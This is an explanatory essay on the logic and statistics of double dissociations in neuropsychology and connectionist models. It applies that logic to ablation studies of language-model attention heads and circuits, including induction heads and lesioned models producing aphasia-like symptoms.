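Shallice showed in 1988 that finding a second patient with the opposite pattern may not rule out difficulty as the explanation. He treated each system as having some amount of a resource, which damage reduces, and asked how performance on each task changes as the resource runs out. Performance on two tasks can decline at different rates even when both depend on the same system. He called a dissociation a resource artefact when these different rates are enough to explain it.

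Suppose a single system performs two tasks. Performance on Task I drops little until the damage is severe and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines more steadily. Patient A has mild damage to this system, and patient B has severe damage to it.

| | Task I | Task II | Better task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A (mild damage) | 95 | 70 | Task I |
| Patient B (severe damage) | 5 | 20 | Task II |

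Patient A scores 25 points higher on Task I than on Task II, and patient B scores 15 points higher on Task II than on Task I, so they show opposite dissociations. But A outscores B on both tasks, by 90 points on Task I and 50 on Task II, as one would expect if B had just lost more of the same capacity. Someone who compared only each patient's own two scores would miss this and might conclude that there are two separate systems.

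The curves in this example are plausible. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) construct a similar case in which one patient has lost 25% of a resource and another 70%. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on the other barely changes until 30% of the resource is gone. They note that researchers often assume proportional decline, although it is fairly rare in studies of attention.

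Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. In a crossover, A performs better than B on Task I and B performs better than A on Task II. Suppose that B had scored 85 on Task II instead of 20. A single resource could no longer explain the scores. To write this out, let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of resource that A and B have left, and let $f_1(r)$ and $f_2(r)$ be performance on the two tasks with an amount $r$. Assume that extra resource never makes performance worse. Then

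$$f_1(r_A) > f_1(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_2(r_A) \ge f_2(r_B)$$

If both tasks depend on a single resource, A's better score on Task I means that A has more of it, so A must do at least as well as B on Task II. But B scores 85 on Task II and A scores 70. The contradiction holds whatever the shape of the performance curves, as long as neither falls as the resource grows.

Teuber required each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other, but the differences between the patients also have to be reliable. Suppose normal performance starts at 80, and patient A scores 79 on Task II while patient B scores 81. A then counts as impaired and B as normal, but a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

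The proof also relies on universality, because it uses the same curves for both patients. If B had always been unusually good at Task II, B might outscore A on it even after losing more of the resource. The proof also rules out only single-resource explanations. Two components that both contribute to both tasks can produce a crossover if Task I depends more on one and Task II more on the other. Some simulated networks without separate modules also produce double dissociations.

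Milner and colleagues found a clear crossover when they compared HM and two other amnesic patients with KM, who had lost the front of both frontal lobes. In one test, the patients had to sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. In the other, they had to pick out 12 faces they had seen 90 seconds earlier from an array of 25. KM made only one mistake with the faces but kept sorting cards by rules that no longer applied. The amnesic patients did poorly with the faces but made few errors like KM's on the cards.

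Milner and colleagues add that HM's amnesia probably helped him with the cards, because he quickly forgot a rule once it had stopped working. This contradicts the assumption that losing a resource never improves performance, so part of the gap between HM and KM on the cards may come from HM's memory loss. The memory loss can't explain the whole gap, since KM's tendency to repeat old responses was strong even for a patient with frontal damage.

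### Deciding that a difference is real

All of this assumes that the differences are real, which is hard to establish with single patients. The conventional criteria for a dissociation require only that the patient score below a cutoff on one task and above it on the other. If the cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations below the healthy average, a patient who scores 1.7 below on one task and 1.6 below on the other meets the criteria, although the two scores are practically the same.

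John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and colleagues therefore also required the difference between the patient's two scores to be abnormally large compared with the same difference in healthy controls. A dissociation is "classical" if the patient is impaired on only one task, and "strong" if the patient is impaired on both but much more on one.

Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out the calculations. To test for a deficit on one task, a researcher compares the patient's score $y^*$ with the mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s$ of $n$ controls:

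$$t = \frac{y^* - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

The result is compared with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Researchers used to treat the controls' mean and standard deviation as if they were exact values for the whole population, which produces too many false positives when the control group is small. To measure the size of a dissociation, the researcher expresses both of the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control mean, as $z_1$ and $z_2$, and calculates

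$$Z = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks among controls. The correlation matters a great deal. If a patient's scores are 1.5 standard deviations apart, $Z$ is 1.06 when the tasks are unrelated and 3.35 when they correlate at 0.9. People who do well on one of two closely related tasks nearly always do well on the other, so even a moderate gap is unusual. To decide whether the gap is significant, Crawford and Garthwaite use a more elaborate version, the revised standardised difference test, which allows for small control groups.

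Simulations support the extra requirement. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found that the conventional criteria had very high error rates when simulated patients had equal deficits on both tasks. The rates were acceptable once the difference between the tasks also had to be abnormal. *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2006) found that the conventional criteria misclassified up to 55.1% of simulated patients with equal deficits when strong and classical dissociations were counted together.

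The revised test starts to give too many false positives when a patient's scores on both tasks are more than two standard deviations below average, and the problem is worst for severely impaired patients. In one simulation that Rittmo and McIntosh cite, the error rate reached 35% for patients eight standard deviations below average on both tasks. Crawford and colleagues turned to Bayesian methods partly for this reason.

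These tests also miss many real dissociations. Recruiting more controls helps only a little, because it improves the estimate of how much healthy people vary but doesn't reduce the variation the patient has to stand out against. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* proposes requiring only the abnormal difference between tasks, not a clear deficit on either one. In its simulations, this criterion detected more dissociations and kept false positives low. The proposal seems sensible, particularly since strong dissociations were often labelled as classical in Crawford and Garthwaite's own simulations.

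Researchers agree less about whom to compare the patient with. Crawford and colleagues use healthy people. Bates and colleagues object that healthy people often score near 100% on clinical tests, so their scores barely vary and don't show how performance declines with damage. They recommend using a large group of patients at risk of the same kinds of deficit.

Testing many cases also raises the risk of finding a dissociation by chance. *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection* ran 56 single-case tests and lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009 to compensate. A similar correction would be sensible when searching GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, because a threshold of 0.05 would flag about seven heads by chance even if none showed a real dissociation.

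The revised test compares one patient's scores on two tasks. Two patients can pass it in opposite directions without showing a crossover, because that also requires comparing the patients with each other on each task. For example, the invented patients A and B could both pass if A scored 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, while B scored 5 and 20, even though one damaged system produced all four scores.

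## Objections to double dissociation and the replies

A crossover between two patients rules out the possibility that they have lost different amounts of a single resource. Neuropsychologists usually want to conclude more than that, namely that the healthy mind has a separate component, or module, for each task. This takes several further assumptions. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* identifies two of them: the mind is a set of discrete components, and damage can affect one of these while leaving the rest intact. Suppose patient A fails only Task II and patient B fails only Task I. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

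1. The mind consists of discrete components, and every healthy person has the same ones.
2. When damage affects one component, the others go on working as they did before.
3. The two patients' scores reflect which components they lost, and are not just rare extremes among the many results that similar damage can produce.
4. Opposite deficits arise only if each task depends on a component that the other task does not use.

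If all four are true, Task I and Task II have separate modules. Critics have produced cases against each of them.

### Premise 1: the mind has discrete components

Tim Shallice, who did much to refine the method, also gave one of the simplest counterexamples. Brain damage can leave a blind patch in the visual field, so one patient might see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, while another shows the reverse. Treated as two tasks, seeing at 9 degrees and seeing at 15 degrees doubly dissociate. Yet the cells that serve the two points do the same job on different parts of one continuous map, so Shallice thought it made little sense to assign them to different subsystems. The dissociation does show that different tissue serves the two points, which is the kind of localisation Teuber was interested in, but it doesn't show that there are two modules.

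Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?*, object that researchers have to assume modules before they can find a double dissociation. Their example is reading disorders, where a double dissociation requires "pure" cases, meaning patients who have lost one reading ability and nothing else relevant. Which other deficits disqualify a patient depends on which modules the researcher already believes in. When a case turns out to be impure, researchers add to the list of exclusions and look for a purer one. Each new pattern of deficits can also lead them to propose another module, so the process has no obvious end.

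This seems right as an objection to using dissociations to prove that the mind is modular. It is weaker when two theories both assume modules and disagree about how they connect. KF's results counted against the serial theory of memory whether or not every part of the mind is a module. Davies also points out that the field's modules needn't be the sealed-off kind that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described.

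The other half of premise 1, that healthy people share the same components, is open to objection even if it is true, because people may divide work between those components differently. Many models of reading aloud have two pathways, one that goes through a word's meaning and one that goes directly from spelling to sound. In work that Davies reviews, David Plaut and colleagues propose that the direct pathway may never fully learn irregular words such as "pint", because the meaning pathway helps with them. A patient whose meaning pathway was damaged would then rhyme "pint" with "mint". Yet some patients with damaged word meanings read irregular words normally. Plaut and colleagues explain this by supposing that people divide the work between the pathways differently. Max Coltheart calls this explanation circular, since nobody can measure how a patient's pathways divided the work before the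 injury.

### Premise 2: the rest of the system works as before

In 1994 Martha Farah named premise 2 the "locality assumption" and argued that it is probably false in general. Medler (2005) explains that the assumption goes with a view of the mind as a set of isolable modules. A module that uses only its own information will work the same way after damage elsewhere, but if components constantly influence each other, damage to one will change how the others work.

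One of Farah's examples concerns patients with damage to one parietal lobe. Once something has drawn their attention to their good side, they are slow to notice a target on the other side. Farah described a network model that can explain this slowness without the obvious assumption that the patients have lost a component for disengaging attention. The model has no such component. Its two sides compete for attention, and damaging one makes it a weaker competitor, so the undamaged side holds attention longer.

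Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, disagreed. He argued that models of this kind count against strict modules but not against the locality assumption, which holds that the effects of damage stay within the damaged part. The disagreement matters for anyone who ablates part of a network, because a researcher can give up the idea that each part has a single job more easily than the locality assumption.

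In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater describes a case where the damage stays local but the inference still fails. A healthy person uses the legs and the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures the right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures both legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. This is a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts and differ only in their backup strategies. The injury adds no new component, but the left hand takes on a new role, which is enough to mislead an observer.

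### Premise 3: the patients are not just extreme cases

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network to turn the sound of a noun into its plural and the sound of a verb into its past tense. The network had 130 input units, one layer of 200 hidden units, and 160 output units. It learned 2,280 nouns, 26 of them irregular, and 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. All the words went through the same connections, so the network had no separate routes for regular and irregular words.

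Juola and Plunkett then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact network and deleting a random 3% of its connections. They scored each damaged copy as a percentage of the intact network's performance. Scores on regular verbs and on irregular nouns each formed a skewed bell curve. The two were correlated, but loosely enough that some lesions spared the verbs and harmed the nouns, while others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett conclude that such double dissociations can be the tails of one distribution. Neurologists see many patients with general impairments but write up the few with striking ones.

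Their paper shows scatter plots and doesn't count the dissociations. Plunkett and Bandelow counted them in a larger 2006 study, which Davies reports. They made 13,720 lesions, each removing 580 connections, or 1% of the total. By their strictest definition, a network was intact on a class of words if it kept at least 95% of its original performance, and impaired if it kept 50% or less. In 126 damaged networks, regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired, while one network showed the reverse.

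So a single-route network can produce this double dissociation, but very rarely. Davies estimates a probability of about 1.3 in a million that two damaged networks drawn at random would form such a pair (2 × 126/13,720 × 1/13,720). Published patients aren't a random sample, however, and a researcher who searches through enough patients can expect to find such a rare case.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that many double dissociations in networks appear only because the networks are too small. In a small network, one connection's contribution to an output unit can exceed the unit's total input, because other contributions partly cancel it. Cutting that connection changes the output sharply, and the change can go in any direction. In a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, many contributions were larger than the total they fed into when there were 30 hidden units, but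 very few were when there were 100. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Chater found that as networks grew, double dissociations gave way to single ones in which regular items survived damage better, because the weight changes from training on one regular item also help the others. To avoid the artefact, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

It is unclear whether this covers Plunkett's networks, which had 200 hidden units but thousands of words to learn. The count of 126 to 1 fits Bullinaria's account, since the irregular words were nearly always the ones impaired. But Bullinaria also found that general damage to even a large network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between regular and irregular items, if the irregular ones are common and the regular ones rare. Frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects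 the regular ones, and different kinds of damage weaken these two protections at different rates.

### Premise 4: opposite deficits need separate components

Chater's main objection is that the two tasks may share nearly everything. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same digestive system handles both foods, with a small chemical difference, but someone who knew no anatomy might infer two systems. Strictly speaking, the example doesn't contradict Premise 4, because each food does depend on something that the other doesn't. The mistake is to infer separate systems when the tasks differ in only one tiny part. The size of the deficit doesn't show how large that part is, because losing even a tiny part can abolish one task completely.

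Premise 4 itself fails when both tasks use every component but in different proportions. Chater imagines a javelin thrower and a shot-putter whose blisters are on different parts of the same hand. A small calculation shows how this works. Let two modules, $M_1$ and $M_2$, each have a strength of 100 in a healthy person, and let performance be

$$\text{Task I} = 0.8M_1 + 0.2M_2, \qquad \text{Task II} = 0.2M_1 + 0.8M_2$$

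Halving $M_1$ gives scores of 60 on Task I and 90 on Task II, and halving $M_2$ gives the reverse. The crossover is clear even though both modules serve both tasks. With patients, a score of 90 might well pass as normal, which would hide the evidence that the modules are shared.

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes the results of systematically damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal the modules in such a system.

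The best-known network counterexample comes from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which examines a network that reads words aloud through their meanings. Plaut had built the network with Shallice, and an early report, *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991), describes it in detail. Thirty-two letter units feed 10 intermediate units, which feed 98 units that stand for features of meaning. A loop through 10 "clean-up" units then pulls a rough meaning towards the exact one. The second half of the network has a similar design and turns meanings into sounds. The network learned 40 words in pairs, each with a concrete and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The concrete words averaged 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7.

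Plaut and Shallice randomly deleted a share of one set of connections at a time in the half of the network that goes from letters to meanings, with 50 lesions for each location and severity. Across all lesions, the network read 55% of concrete words correctly and 49% of abstract ones. The advantage for concrete words came almost entirely from damage to the direct pathway from letters to meaning. Mild damage to the clean-up loop favored neither kind of word, but after 50% or 70% of the loop's connections were deleted, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones. In the comparison that Davies cites from the 1995 paper, removing 20% of the direct connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words, and removing 70% of the loop's connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

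Real patients show both patterns. A patient known as PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while another, CAV, read 36% and 55%. The network's results arise because concrete words have many features, which help the clean-up loop correct a poor first guess. Abstract words depend more on the first guess being right. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that standard reasoning would instead take these results as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

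These effects are averages over many lesions, so they are not tails of a distribution, but the effects of individual lesions varied much more. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, point out that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit. They built a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for sounds and one for meanings, and trained it ten times from different starting weights on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They damaged ten copies of each trained network, removing between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning units produced double dissociations at every level of severity, with some copies worse on concrete words and others worse on abstract ones. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words.

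Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results and says the only disagreement is over whether to call the two damaged locations "modules". That slightly understates the problem. The double dissociation did reflect a real difference, since one pathway produces an initial answer and the other corrects it. But a researcher who knew only the reading scores would label them the abstract-word pathway and the concrete-word pathway, even though neither holds only one kind of word.

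### Reversed association

One reply to these objections is to ask for a more demanding pattern of results than a crossover, because having more of a resource can sometimes make performance worse. If raising some quantity helps one task and harms the other, two patients with different amounts of it will show a crossover. Davies describes a network in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed one number, the gain, which multiplies the input to the hidden units. At low gain the network was better at new items than at exceptions, and at high gain it was better at exceptions.

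In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a pattern that excludes this too, which they called a reversed association. It requires one pair of conditions in which the scores on both tasks move together and another pair in which they move in opposite directions. Three lesions are enough:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 90 | 40 |
| Lesion 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Lesion 3 | 50 | 30 |

Performance on Task I gets worse from lesion 1 to lesion 2, while performance on Task II gets better. From lesion 1 to lesion 3, both get worse. Suppose all six scores depend on a single process, and that more of this process either always improves a task's score or always lowers it. The Task I scores then imply that the lesions fall in the order 1, 2, 3 along that process. Task II scores should rise or fall steadily in the same order, but they go from 40 up to 70 and then down to 30. A single process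 can produce this pattern only if one of the tasks improves over part of the process's range and declines over another part.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accept this result but dispute Dunn and Kirsner's further inference that a reversed association shows the underlying processes to be independent of each other. They give a counterexample in which a second process weakens as the first strengthens. Let performance on one task be $p_1 + p_2$, where $p_2 = -p_1^2$. Performance is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If the other task depends only on $p_1$ and improves as it increases, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give scores of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.09 on the first task and steadily rising scores on the second. The two tasks therefore show a reversed association even though the second process depends entirely on the first.

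Inferring independent processes from a double dissociation requires assuming that both processes help with both tasks and that the processes rise and fall together. Under those assumptions, an ordinary crossover would already rule out a single process. The second assumption is a particular problem for language models, because some components become more active when a researcher ablates others.

### Inference to the best explanation

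Davies thinks much of this debate attacks the claim that separate modules are the only possible explanation of the results, a claim he finds clearly stated in few neuropsychology texts. The network studies refute premise 4 if it is read that way, but scientific evidence almost never entails a theory. On his account, researchers infer separate modules because they explain the results better than the alternatives do, and the network models are useful because they add serious alternatives.

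He expresses part of this comparison with Bayes' theorem. Let $D$ be the double dissociation, $T_2$ a theory with two routes, and $T_1$ a theory with one:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

Suppose other evidence makes the one-route theory 20 times as probable as the two-route theory, and the double dissociation is 10 times as likely if there are two routes as if there is one. Observing the dissociation then lowers the odds in favor of the one-route theory, but that theory is still twice as probable as its rival.

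The figure of 1.3 in a million estimates $P(D \mid T_1)$, but it gives little reason to prefer either theory without an estimate of $P(D \mid T_2)$ to compare it with. Davies suggests getting that estimate from a network with two routes, one trained only on regular verbs and the other only on irregular ones, and damaging it at random in the same way. How often each deficit occurs is also evidence. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that one-route accounts require one deficit to be more common and two-route accounts don't, so a count like 126 to 1 would favour a one-route account.

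Davies also argues that knowing where the damage is helps, even though a theory of the mind doesn't mention locations in the brain. Such a theory doesn't predict double dissociations either, without added assumptions about how brain damage affects its components. With those assumptions, evidence that two lesions don't overlap can strengthen the case for separate modules.

Chater ends up close to this view, despite his objections. He thinks each piece of evidence has to be judged on its merits, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

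### When the experimenter controls the lesions

Several of these problems arise because researchers cannot choose what damage their patients have. With a trained network, a researcher can test each pathway before damaging it, so Coltheart's objection about unknown division of labour no longer applies. For Shallice's visual-field case, the researcher can make lesions at points between the two locations. If the deficit shifts gradually from one task to the other, the locations are probably parts of one map. When tasks share modules unequally, varying the severity of each lesion will show both scores falling at different rates. Chater's example of prawns and peanuts can be resolved by damaging the rest of the digestive system and showing that this causes trouble with both foods.

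Juola and Plunkett's objection is harder to answer. Repeating a lesion doesn't help, because the same damage to the same network gives the same scores on the same words. Their dissociations are real properties of particular lesions, but a researcher who ablates every head in a model and reports the most striking pair makes the selection error they warn about. A researcher can address this by choosing the pair on one set of prompts, testing it on another, and comparing it with many random lesions of the same size.

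Farah's objection still applies almost in full, because undoing a lesion afterwards doesn't change how the other components behaved while it was in place. Van Orden and colleagues' objection still partly applies, because researchers no longer have to search for pure cases but still decide what counts as one task.

Controlling the lesions also doesn't show what each part does. By repeating the experiment on Plaut's network, a researcher could reliably find that one pathway matters more for abstract words and the other for concrete ones. To find out that one makes a guess and the other corrects it, the researcher would have to run a different experiment and examine the meaning units before and after the clean-up loop acts.

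## Double dissociations from ablating parts of a language model

Instead of looking for a second patient with the opposite deficit, a researcher studying a language model can produce that deficit by ablating a different part of the same model. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* to find out how language models copy text. They drew on two-pathway models of reading aloud, in which damage to the direct pathway from spelling to sound can cause deep dyslexia. One patient in a 1966 report read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he still understood the words but had lost their spelling. Feucht and colleagues suspected that language models also have two routes for copying text, one that works token by token and one that works word by word.

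### Finding the heads that copy

Earlier work had found attention heads, called induction heads, that copy repeated text token by token. Suppose a prompt contains "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later a second "w". An induction head at the second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and they looked for another kind, concept induction heads, that copy a whole word at once.

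Their test uses activation patching. The donor prompt contains a string of random tokens and a name of several tokens, then the same random tokens again and the first token of the name. In the recipient prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers patch one head's output at the last random token, just before the name begins for the second time. They then measure how much this raises the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$, one position later. A head that copies only the next token has no reason to affect the token after that. The head's concept-copying score is the average rise over a set $C$ of 1,024 names:

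$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left[ P(c_2 \mid \text{patched run}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{recipient run}) \right]$$

For the token-copying score, they put random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the very next token instead.

In all four models tested, token-copying and concept-copying scores were either unrelated across heads or negatively correlated. Token-copying heads mostly attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept-copying heads tended to attend to the last token of the coming word, where models usually gather information about the whole word. The separation isn't perfect, since the head with the third-highest token-copying score in Llama-2-7B also attended quite strongly to the ends of words.

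### Ablating each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues ranked every head by each score and mean-ablated the top $k$ heads in each ranking, using averages over 1,024 random documents. Their prompts list ten words and then start a second list that repeats or transforms the first, such as French words followed by their English translations. The model has to supply the tenth item. In Llama-2-7B, the two ablations had these effects:

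| Task | Concept-copying heads ablated | Token-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into English | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copy nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. Feucht and colleagues also ablated the top 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had it copy a sentence word for word, but it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, wrote the same calculation in a more compact form. These errors resemble the patient's substitution of "parrot" for "canary".

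### Applying the crossover test

Here, two ablated copies of Llama-2-7B take the place of the two patients. The copy without its concept-copying heads does better on nonsense tokens, and the copy without its token-copying heads does better on translation, so the results show a crossover.

Feucht and colleagues varied $k$, the number of heads removed. Each ablation therefore gives a curve of accuracy against $k$, which makes the test stronger. If the model had a single copying resource and each ablation removed some of it, plotting translation accuracy against nonsense-copying accuracy would put every ablated model on one line that never slopes downwards. Llama-2-7B gives two separate lines. Translation gets worse along one while nonsense copying holds steady, and the reverse happens along the other. So the results can't be explained by one ablation simply doing more damage than the other.

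Feucht and colleagues plot accuracy as a share of the intact model's accuracy on each task. This scaling doesn't affect the crossover, which compares two copies of the model on the same task. It would matter more in a comparison between tasks, because Llama-2-7B was poor at synonyms even when intact. They also chose the heads with one kind of prompt and tested them with another, so they weren't just picking out the most striking lesions after the fact, a practice Juola and Plunkett warned of among neurologists.

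The pattern is weaker in some other cases, such as Pythia-6.9B, where ablating the token-copying heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of head may be partly fused. If ablating the token-copying heads harms translation as much as ablating the concept-copying heads does, the crossover disappears. Ablating the token-copying heads would then be at least as harmful on both tasks, and a single resource could explain the results.

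In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the concept-copying heads also harmed nonsense copying. That alone doesn't remove the crossover, which depends only on which copy of the model does better on each task. But it makes the two routes look less independent.

The dissociation also depends on word length. For a one-token word, copying the next token copies the whole word. When Feucht and colleagues limited the French words to one token each, ablating Llama-2-7B's concept-copying heads impaired translation less, though a gap between the tasks remained. The gap was clearer for words of two or three tokens. The token-copying heads may therefore help translate short words, and the labels "semantic" and "verbatim" fit the two sets of heads best when words are long.

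### A grid of circuits and tasks

A double dissociation tests two lesions on two tasks, which gives a grid of four results. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes a larger version, called a dissociation matrix. Each row is the circuit for one task, each column is a task, and each cell shows how much ablating that row's circuit harms that column's task. If the circuits are specific, the largest numbers lie on the diagonal, which shows the effect of ablating each circuit on its own task. A row of high numbers suggests a component that many tasks rely on, and a column of high numbers suggests a task that relies on many parts of the model.

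Here is an invented grid, with losses of accuracy in percentage points:

| Circuit ablated | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Circuit 2 | 8 | 50 | 5 |
| Circuit 3 | 70 | 65 | 80 |

Every circuit does the most harm to its own task, so each row taken alone looks specific. But ablating circuit 3 harms Task 1 more than ablating circuit 1 does, and it harms Task 2 more than ablating circuit 2 does. Circuit 3 may just be the largest lesion. To find crossovers, we have to compare numbers down the columns. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the harm to task $j$ from ablating circuit $i$, circuits $i$ and $j$ show a crossover when

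$$\Delta_{ii} > \Delta_{ji} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{jj} > \Delta_{ij}$$

Only circuits 1 and 2 meet this condition.

In practice, ablations may not produce a double dissociation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers six tasks and five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. The circuits shared most of their components, and in Llama-3.2-3B the shared components were mostly MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific to their tasks but far less consistent within each task. Whether a dissociation appears can therefore depend on the size of the ablated units.

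### Formal and functional language tasks

Brain imaging suggests that people have a network that responds to language but not to arithmetic or to reasoning about other minds. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) looks for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It compares five formal tasks with five functional tasks. The formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word, test whether the model gets the form of language right. The functional tasks, such as the Mary-and-John task and naming a country's capital, use language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation.

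For each task, Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections between components by importance and kept just enough of them to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance. They then compared the resulting circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is MIB's faithfulness score for one task's circuit when it is run on another task.

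| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap between circuits shows no sign of a single formal-language network, because formal circuits share only slightly more with each other than with functional ones. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs. Hanna and colleagues checked whether the shared parts obscured a division between formal and functional circuits, but excluding the connections common to all circuits lowered the overall median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

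Cross-task faithfulness gives more support for a division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The same cluster appeared when they rebuilt the circuits from whole components or from single neurons. Still, the typical formal circuit achieved only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

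This grid also differs from the one above in that Hanna and colleagues kept one circuit and corrupted the rest. They therefore tested whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, not whether the task fails without it. Several circuits might each be sufficient for the same task, which they call degeneracy and count as evidence against separate modules. Their results suggest that formal tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms, but the results aren't double dissociations in Teuber's sense.

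Circuit size complicates both measures. The average circuit for gendered pronouns contains 0.40% of the model's connections, while the one for naming categories ("roses are a type of flower") contains 4.75%. Both tasks are formal, but at those sizes their circuits' overlap can't exceed about 0.08, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Large circuits also tend to do better on other tasks.

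### When one lesion is larger than another

Size is a more serious problem when the ablations differ in kind. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters by setting between 25% and 100% of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer at a time. Four of the matrices (query, key, value and output) belong to attention, and three (gate, up and down) to the feed-forward network, or MLP. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms from a test for aphasia, a language disorder that brain damage can cause.

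Feed-forward lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses and attention lesions in 56.8%. Feed-forward lesions more often made the text vague, formulaic or off-topic. When a prompt described a boy pushing a girl, one model kept repeating "the" if its feed-forward gate matrix was damaged and "The boy is pushing the girl" if its attention key matrix was damaged. Neither kind of lesion reproduced human aphasia closely. Human speech samples had unclear meaning three times as often as the lesioned models' text, which more often repeated itself.

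Roll and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of lesion differed by averaging the rate of each symptom under each kind and taking the Euclidean distance between the two lists of averages. The distance was 3.73 percentage points overall and 8.05 when they zeroed the whole matrix.

The two kinds of lesion differ greatly in size. In the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B, the gate matrices hold 103.5 million weights and the key matrices 3.8 million. Roll and colleagues also measured how far ablation moved the residual stream from its normal state. Feed-forward ablation disturbed it up to ten times more than key ablation in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but about twice as much in Gemma.

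This matters because Roll and colleagues' results don't show a clear crossover. Seven symptoms account for nearly all of the 3.73-point distance, and feed-forward lesions produced more of each. The different mix of symptoms could therefore be one of Shallice's resource artefacts, produced by a larger lesion of the same system. Roll and colleagues subtracted each lesion's average symptom rate and still found a distance of 3.21 points, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the subtraction removes the overall amount of damage only if all symptoms increase at the same rate.

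As a better check, Roll and colleagues paired each of 96 feed-forward lesions with an attention lesion in the same layer that moved the final residual stream by almost the same amount. The median distance between the paired lesions' symptoms was 28.3 points. This can't be compared directly with 3.73, because it comes from pairs of single lesions, which chance affects much more than averages over hundreds of lesions.

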